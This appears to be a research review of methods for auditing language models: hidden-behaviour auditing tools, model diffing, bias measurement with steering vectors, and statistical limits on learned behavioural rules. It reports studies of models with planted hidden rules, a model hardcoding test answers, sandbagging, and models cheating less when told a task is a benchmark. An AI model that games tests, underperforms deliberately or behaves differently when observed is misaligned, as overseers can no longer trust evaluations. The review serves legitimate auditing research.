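Side effects of training can also change which tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 small Gemma models with planted decision rules, such as when to buy a car. The original training had made the models worse at general conversation, so the researchers planted the same rules again by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more useful the logit lens tended to become for recovering its rule. In 19 other models, the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge.

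Such damage is probably not the main reason white-box tools did badly on AuditBench's KTO models. The three models that Sheshadri and colleagues checked kept 95.4% of the original Llama's ability to follow instructions. But an error in the first version of the KTO data had taught some models to write the user's next message after their own. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so the current figures differ from those published in February 2026.

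### Evidence that does not lead to an answer

Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The simplest reason for it is that the agent often ignored its tools. The agent never tried unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When the agent used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

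A tool can also distract the agent. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it queried the model about a third as often as in chat-only runs, and in half the runs with Petri it used those queries to ask about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. As a result, Petri helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The agent identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 with chat alone, but concern for animal welfare in 37 with Petri and 60 with chat alone. Honesty steering was worse because it made models confess to faults they didn't have.

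Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right rule. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Recognising that a feature fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the feature.

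The sparse autoencoder did help with a behaviour that was easier to guess from its topic. Some models are sceptical of AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. In one group, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with the autoencoder, whose features about regulation and criticism of government gave it a subject to ask about. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to activations.

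Another approach is to train the model to state the rule itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of Llama models and trained one small add-on that makes any of them describe what it has learned. On the original AuditBench models, an agent with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) blended the weights of pairs of models to create extra training examples, which raised the rate of correct descriptions by a further 4.7 points.

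The add-on needs access to the model's weights, but its output is an ordinary sentence that the agent can test. Testing is necessary because these reports are often wrong. The add-on described sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 33.0% of answers from two models that did sandbag and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not.

The add-on also works less well on behaviours that the model already had before the add-on was trained, including those that nobody planted. For two AuditBench behaviours, correct descriptions fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10% when Shenoy and colleagues trained the add-on on a model that already had the behaviour.

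### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviours in responses to real user prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When an agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The agent found the behavioural rule "the model misstates the range if the parameter names suggest one" by changing the prompt and counting errors.

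The researchers used thousands of such edits to test white-box tools. A second agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. Predictions made with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in sentences were no better than predictions made from the conversation alone. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies.

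The tools usually named both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the sentence-writing tool stated a cause for only 0.6%. A rule needs that link, because knowing that a model represents "range" and then makes an error does not show that the parameter names caused the error.

The researchers excluded tools that alter activations, because these could approximate the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. The finding therefore applies only to reading a model's internals.

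### Describing how two models differ

Auditors can also search for unknown behaviours by comparing a model with an earlier version or a competing model. The resulting rules take the form "model A does this more than model B". Two studies compared sparse autoencoders with summaries written by a language model for this task and reached different conclusions.

Both studies used a sparse autoencoder as Movva and colleagues did, to analyse text rather than the models that wrote it. The method passes every answer through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for features that are active more often in one model's answers than in the other's. It doesn't need access to either model's internals, so these studies compare two black-box methods.

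*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the autoencoder identified bigger differences between models' answers than language models did. For example, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. Using language models alone cost two to eight times as much, partly because they had to reread the answers for every new comparison, while the autoencoder's features could be reused.

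Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language model method and found the two about equal. They also argued that the earlier measure, the difference in how often two models show a behaviour, combines two things. Let f be the share of answer pairs to which a description applies, and a the share of those in which it picks the right model. A score of this type is then

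f × (2a − 1).

A description that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The table applies the formula to some of the descriptions from the study.

| Models compared | Method | Description | Accuracy (a) | Frequency (f) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before and after training on risky financial advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
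| Same | Autoencoder | Gives potentially harmful or counter-intuitive advice, often with too much confidence | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 0.11 |
| Same | Autoencoder | Uses more table symbols, such as pipes and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% | 0.08 |

For Qwen, the autoencoder's description scores about five times as high because it is broader, but the language model's description is a clearer warning. Across all descriptions, both methods averaged more than 87% accuracy for Qwen and for a trained version of Gemma. For the two Gemini versions, the autoencoder averaged 72.3% and the language model 63.4%. The language model's descriptions were consistently more general, averaging 3.8 to 4.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder's.

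Neither method found that the Gemma model had learned to assume the user is a woman. Both reported side effects of its training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues judged that only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption. Even on those, it appeared in fewer than 7% of answers, a rate not significantly different from the original model's. A sample of ordinary prompts can easily miss a rare behaviour, and no method of summarising the answers can then find it.

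### Measuring dependence on a known concept

An auditor who already suspects that gender matters has an easier task, because they only need to measure its effect. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) measures the effects of gender and race on simulated decisions about loans, criminal convictions, university admissions and medical diagnoses.

They first found a direction v in the model's activations that separates, for example, feminine from masculine text. They then removed any gender information from the prompt and changed its activations h to

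h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv.

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how much gender signal h already contains. The first part of the formula removes that signal, and the second adds a chosen amount. The researchers varied λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2 and fitted a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

For loans, the output was the probability of rating an applicant a bad credit risk. The table compares the slope with three black-box tests on the same 1,000 applicants. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as bad risks less often.

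| Model | Steering (points per unit of λ) | "Female" or "male" in the profile (points) | Names almost exclusive to one sex (points) | Names about 90% or more one sex (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.7 | +1.1 | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |

Changing the stated gender suggests that Llama is nearly unbiased, while steering suggests that it clearly depends on gender. Tests with the most strongly gendered names support the steering result, and for Fin-Llama3 they also agree with it on the direction of the bias. Both kinds of test found little bias in most models for admissions and diagnoses, so steering does not show bias in every case. Steering also barely changed the influence of other details in the loan applications, such as credit history.

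However, the first two columns of numbers are not directly comparable. Moving λ from −1 to 1 covers the full range of gender signal in the researchers' validation texts, while the word "female" in a loan application may produce a much weaker signal. The effect of names also shrinks quickly when slightly less gendered names are included. Steering shows how strongly the model could respond to gender, but real applications may rarely produce a response that strong.

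The results for race are less certain. Saul-7B, a model for legal text, had to decide whether to convict defendants based on a short quotation from each. Steering towards the direction for Black speakers raised convictions by 19.7 points per unit of λ, while switching the quotations from standard English to African American dialect raised them by 2.9. But a steering vector built from other texts raised convictions by only 4.6, and describing the defendant as Black instead of white lowered them by 14.7 points. The researchers note that the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. The dialect vector might also have captured informal language.

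Cyberey and colleagues succeeded with internal access where AuditBench's agent mostly failed, but they didn't have to come up with the hypothesis that gender or race mattered. They also changed the activations instead of only reading them. Changing them seems to matter too, because Karvonen's predictors knew the suspected cause and still gained nothing from reading activations.

A steering score is not yet a behavioural rule, because λ cannot be read from a loan application. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not identify which words in a prompt affect the decision. The name test comes closer, because it suggests that Llama is less likely to rate applicants as bad risks if their first name is almost exclusively female, a condition anyone can check.

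## Rules that fit the sample and fail elsewhere

An explicit rule is only useful if it also holds for inputs that weren't used to find it. Some rules fail because the search tried so many candidates that one fitted the sample by chance, and testing on held-out data usually exposes these. Others do well on held-out data but fail later, when the inputs change or the model stops behaving as it did in the test.

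### How far a search can overstate fidelity

Suppose a researcher picks one rule in advance and tests it on n random prompts. The rule's fidelity in this sample will differ a little from its true fidelity, meaning its fidelity over all prompts from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a large error. The probability that the sample overstates true fidelity by ε or more is at most

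e^(−2nε²).

A search tries M rules and keeps the best. The winner can overstate its fidelity by ε only if at least one of the M rules does, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, M e^(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to d, the chance of error that the researcher accepts, and solving for ε gives

ε = √[(ln M + ln(1/d)) / (2n)].

With 50 predicates, there are 161,800 rules that join up to three conditions with "and", where each condition requires a predicate to be true or false. Of these, 100 have one condition, 4,900 have two and 156,800 have three. The table shows the possible overstatement for d = 0.05.

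| Rules tried | Prompts | Possible overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 500 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 7.3 |
| 161,800 (50 predicates) | 500 | 12.2 |
| 1,313,600 (100 predicates) | 500 | 13.1 |
| 161,800 (50 predicates) | 2,500 | 5.5 |

If the best of the 161,800 rules matches the model on 85% of 500 prompts, the researcher can be confident only that its true fidelity is above about 73%. If the model complies with 75% of prompts, the rule might be worse than always guessing "complies". Doubling the number of predicates widens this 12-point margin by less than a point, because the margin depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm. Searching 161,800 rules instead of testing one widens the margin about as much as cutting the sample from 500 prompts to 100.

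The formula describes a worst case, because many of the 161,800 rules make almost the same predictions and so have fewer separate chances to match the sample by luck. But the worst case is plausible. If every rule predicted at random and their errors were unrelated, the best would match about 60% of the 500 prompts, overstating its true accuracy of 50% by ten points.

The formula is nearly useless for rules written as programs or sentences. An alphabet of 50 characters allows 50²⁰⁰ strings of 200 characters, so with 500 examples the possible overstatement is 89 points. Held-out data avoid the problem if the search never used them. The winning rule then counts as a single rule fixed in advance, and 500 held-out prompts bring the possible overstatement back to 5.5 points, however many rules the search tried. If a researcher tries ten finished rules on the held-out prompts and reports the best,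 it rises to 7.3 points.

All of this assumes the prompts are independent. Ten paraphrases of each of 50 questions make 500 prompts but may carry little more information than 50. With 50 prompts, even the score of a rule fixed in advance could be off by 17 points.

### Triggers too rare to appear

Suppose a model behaves normally unless a prompt contains a trigger that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 prompts. The probability that 1,000 random prompts contain no trigger is

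(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

The rule "always behaves normally" will therefore have perfect fidelity on the sample nine times out of ten. Its true fidelity is 99.99%, but a service that gets ten million prompts a day would still receive the trigger about 1,000 times a day.

Collecting more prompts helps slowly. A researcher needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and about 157,000 for a 95% chance of including it at least ten times, which might be enough to work out what the odd cases have in common. If a behaviour never appears in n random prompts, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 prompts that limit is 0.3%, thirty times the rate of this trigger.

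Researchers who want to find rare triggers therefore have to construct inputs, as AuditBench's agent did, and this requires some idea of what the trigger might be.

### When the inputs change

Held-out prompts usually come from the same source as the prompts used in the search, so they have the same gaps. Suppose a refusal rule matches a model's behaviour on 95% of English prompts and 60% of prompts in other languages. If 98% of the collected prompts are in English, the rule will score about 94% on both the search data and the held-out data. In a product where half the prompts are in other languages, it would score 77.5%. A larger held-out set from the same source would make the 94% estimate more precise but would not reveal this drop.

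A sample provides no evidence about kinds of input it leaves out. If a rule's fidelity is 95% on the kinds of prompt in the sample, and a tenth of the prompts in use are of a new kind, its overall fidelity could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%.

Accounts drawn from a model's internals can fail in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of brackets such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the models seemed to compute each bracket's nesting depth and then attend to the most recent bracket still open. The researchers simplified the vectors that control this attention, in one version to four dimensions.

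The simplified model almost always made the same prediction as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose the finer detail that the original needed for harder strings.

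Friedman and colleagues used a different simplification, forcing the model to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. This made little difference until the strings were nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original model was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often, so anyone relying on the simplified version would instead have overestimated the original.

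They found a similar gap in larger models trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in the Java code made no clear difference to how well they matched. The gap was widest for names that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head left 75% of those predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in one of the other languages.

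These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. A short rule about a chat model leaves out far more detail than their simplifications did, so its fidelity may well fall further on new kinds of input.

### Predicates chosen by looking

Held-out data give a fair score only if they had no influence on the search, and they can easily influence the choice of predicates. A researcher might read all 1,000 responses, notice that many refused prompts mention chemicals, and add the predicate "mentions a chemical". The held-out prompts have then helped to shape the rule, even if the program that fits it never sees them. In the formula, M should count every rule the researcher could have built from anything they might have noticed, and that number is unknown.

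Researchers can also choose predicates with a hoped-for explanation in mind. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) studied six transformers that they had trained to assign grades to school essays. They described each essay by 61 features and trained random forests to predict the transformers' grades. On held-out essays, the forests accounted for 81–95% of the variation in those grades. The researchers checked which features mattered only after measuring this fit, which was sensible because the features that matter in a poor imitation reveal little about the original.

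They next compared the important features with the official marking criteria. For the models that graded expression, features related to the criteria accounted for 90–95% of the importance, compared with 12–18% for the models that graded spelling, grammar and other conventions. But the researchers had designed several features with the criteria in mind and decided themselves which features counted as related, so some of the match for expression was built in. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore treat these percentages as descriptive.

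Predicate names also need checking. One of the 61 features is labelled "average word frequency", but the program calculates it from word length and uses no data on how common the words are. A rule built on it would appear to be about rare vocabulary when it was about long words.

### Several rules, one sample

Many different rules can have perfect fidelity on the same sample. Five true-or-false predicates have 32 possible combinations. Suppose the sample contains 20 of them and the model always responds the same way to any given combination. A rule that matches the model on those 20 can predict either refusal or compliance for each of the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules have perfect fidelity. For any combination missing from the sample, half of these rules predict refusal and half predict compliance.

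Held-out data don't help if they contain the same 20 combinations, and preferring the shortest rule helps only if the model's behaviour is simple.

Rules that fit the sample imperfectly can differ even more. Two rules that each match the model on 90% of the same prompts can disagree on up to 20% of them, and on every prompt of a new kind. For example, the two constitutions for the PRISM data had nearly equal accuracy but favoured quite different answers.

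As with rival programs, the remedy is to query the model on inputs where the rules disagree. If the rules agree on every prompt in a large, realistic pool, choosing between them makes no practical difference for prompts of that kind.

### A four-part test for tabular models

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a higher bar than held-out fidelity. Tabular foundation models fill in missing labels in a table. A user might supply past loan applicants with their outcomes and new applicants without, and the model predicts the new outcomes with no further training. The researchers, at the bank Morgan Stanley, studied three such models on 49 data sets and required a rule to meet four conditions:

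1. Its probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. On held-out rows, its top choice agrees with the model's with a κ of at least 0.8, after correcting for chance.
4. It survives an intervention on the model that keeps only the components the rule names.

The first condition requires more than matching the model's label. A rule that gives 51% where the model gives 99% produces the same label but understates how strongly the evidence supports it.

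The proposed rule for the model TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote. At the ninth layer, the model attends to some labelled rows more than others, and the rule adds up the attention to each label. If three past applicants receive weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first and third repaid their loans, the rule gives a 0.7 probability of repayment. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the final internal vectors of the rows with each label and picks the label whose average is closest to the new row's vector. The rules met all four conditions on 40 of the 49 data sets for TabPFNv2 and 43 for TabICLv2. The weighted vote was also the best rule for the third model, Mitra, but its accuracy was 4.5 points below Mitra's, so it failed the second condition.

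The researchers then applied each rule to the internal vectors of all three models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the data sets.

| Model | Model itself | Weighted vote | Five nearest rows | Nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 76.9% |

A rule that works for one of the three models can fail badly on another, even though the models are almost equally accurate.

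Two results in the table weaken the case for the rules a little. TabPFNv2 loses 5.0 points with the vote, more than the gap that ruled the vote out for Mitra. If the loss was at most 3 points on each of the 40 data sets where the vote passed, it must have averaged at least about 14 on the other nine, unless the two analyses were set up differently. For TabICLv2, a vote among the five nearest rows is as accurate as the nearest average, which the researchers chose partly for simplicity because it has no adjustable settings.

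The interventions provide stronger evidence. When the researchers made TabPFNv2 attend equally to every row at the ninth layer, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common label. This shows that the attention pattern is necessary, though later layers may contribute when there are many possible labels. The rules could also be used to predict how to break the models. If TabPFNv2 takes a weighted vote, changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention should corrupt its answers, and it did. Even so, Biloš and colleagues describe the rules as accounts of input-output behaviour and do not claim that the models compute their answers this way.

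Parts of this test would also work for the rule "refuses when the prompt names a medicine and asks for a dose". A researcher could check whether the rule predicts how often the model refuses each prompt over repeated runs. They could then rewrite the refused prompts, keeping only the medicine and the question about the dose. If the refusals stopped, the rule would have left out something they depended on.

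### Same answers for different reasons

*Surrogate Fidelity* compares what pairs of models rely on as well as what they answer. Its main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage, and 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The researchers, at Meta, recorded each model's log-odds for "true" against "false", then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. They measured agreement between two models with r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a linear fit to the other's.

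The median pair of models had an r² of 0.72 for their answers and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. When single words were deleted instead, the r² for these effects fell to 0.17. Randomness in the models' outputs explains little of this, since repeated runs of the sentence test put the highest achievable agreement at about 0.91 or more.

The contrast between answers and reasons is less clear once the correct answer is held fixed.

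| Questions compared | r² for answers | r² for effects of deleting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Two models that are usually right will agree strongly over a mixed set of questions, because both give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones. Much of the 0.72 comes from this shared accuracy. J-Miner's scorecards had the same problem, since refitting them to the correct labels barely changed their fidelity. The reversal in the last two rows looks larger than it is, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower r². But agreement about which sentences matter stays near 0.5 in every row, so the models rely on partly different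 evidence.

Similar internals did not guarantee similar reasons either. The open models distributed attention across sentences in similar ways (median r² of 0.90), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in how deletions affected another model (median r² of 0.002).

An open model could still sometimes explain a closed one. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in the passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, and guessing was right 29% of the time. On the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict when its explanation would also apply to GPT-4o.

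The deletion test for J-Miner's rules worked on the same principle, and refusal rules could take it too.

### Rules learned from a model that suspects a test

Rule induction normally uses prompts that researchers wrote or selected, and recent models often detect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without behaving differently, so the important evidence is whether its behaviour changes.

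*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the forum user peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in which models worked on a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Some runs opened with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%. The rule "does not take the shortcut" would therefore match Fable 5.2 on 93% of runs with the line and 66% without it. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

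Models do not always behave better when they think they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured raised success when the description was correct and lowered it when wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test in their reasoning.

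The missing predicate may therefore be what the model believes about the purpose of a task, which is awkward to use because the belief is not written in the prompt. The simpler predicate "looks like a test" can be missed for a different reason. If every prompt in the sample looks like a test, adding this condition to a rule doesn't change its score, even on held-out data, so the scores give no basis for including it.

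White-box tools can help detect the problem, but nobody has yet used them to measure its effect. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used internal readouts to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, and found signs of this in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct a rule learned from such transcripts.

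The most direct way to check a rule learned in tests is to score it on records of ordinary use, but outside auditors usually don't have the records that the company running the model has. They can instead write each prompt in two versions, one that resembles a test and one that resembles a real request, so that the search can detect the difference. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its safety tests and real use.
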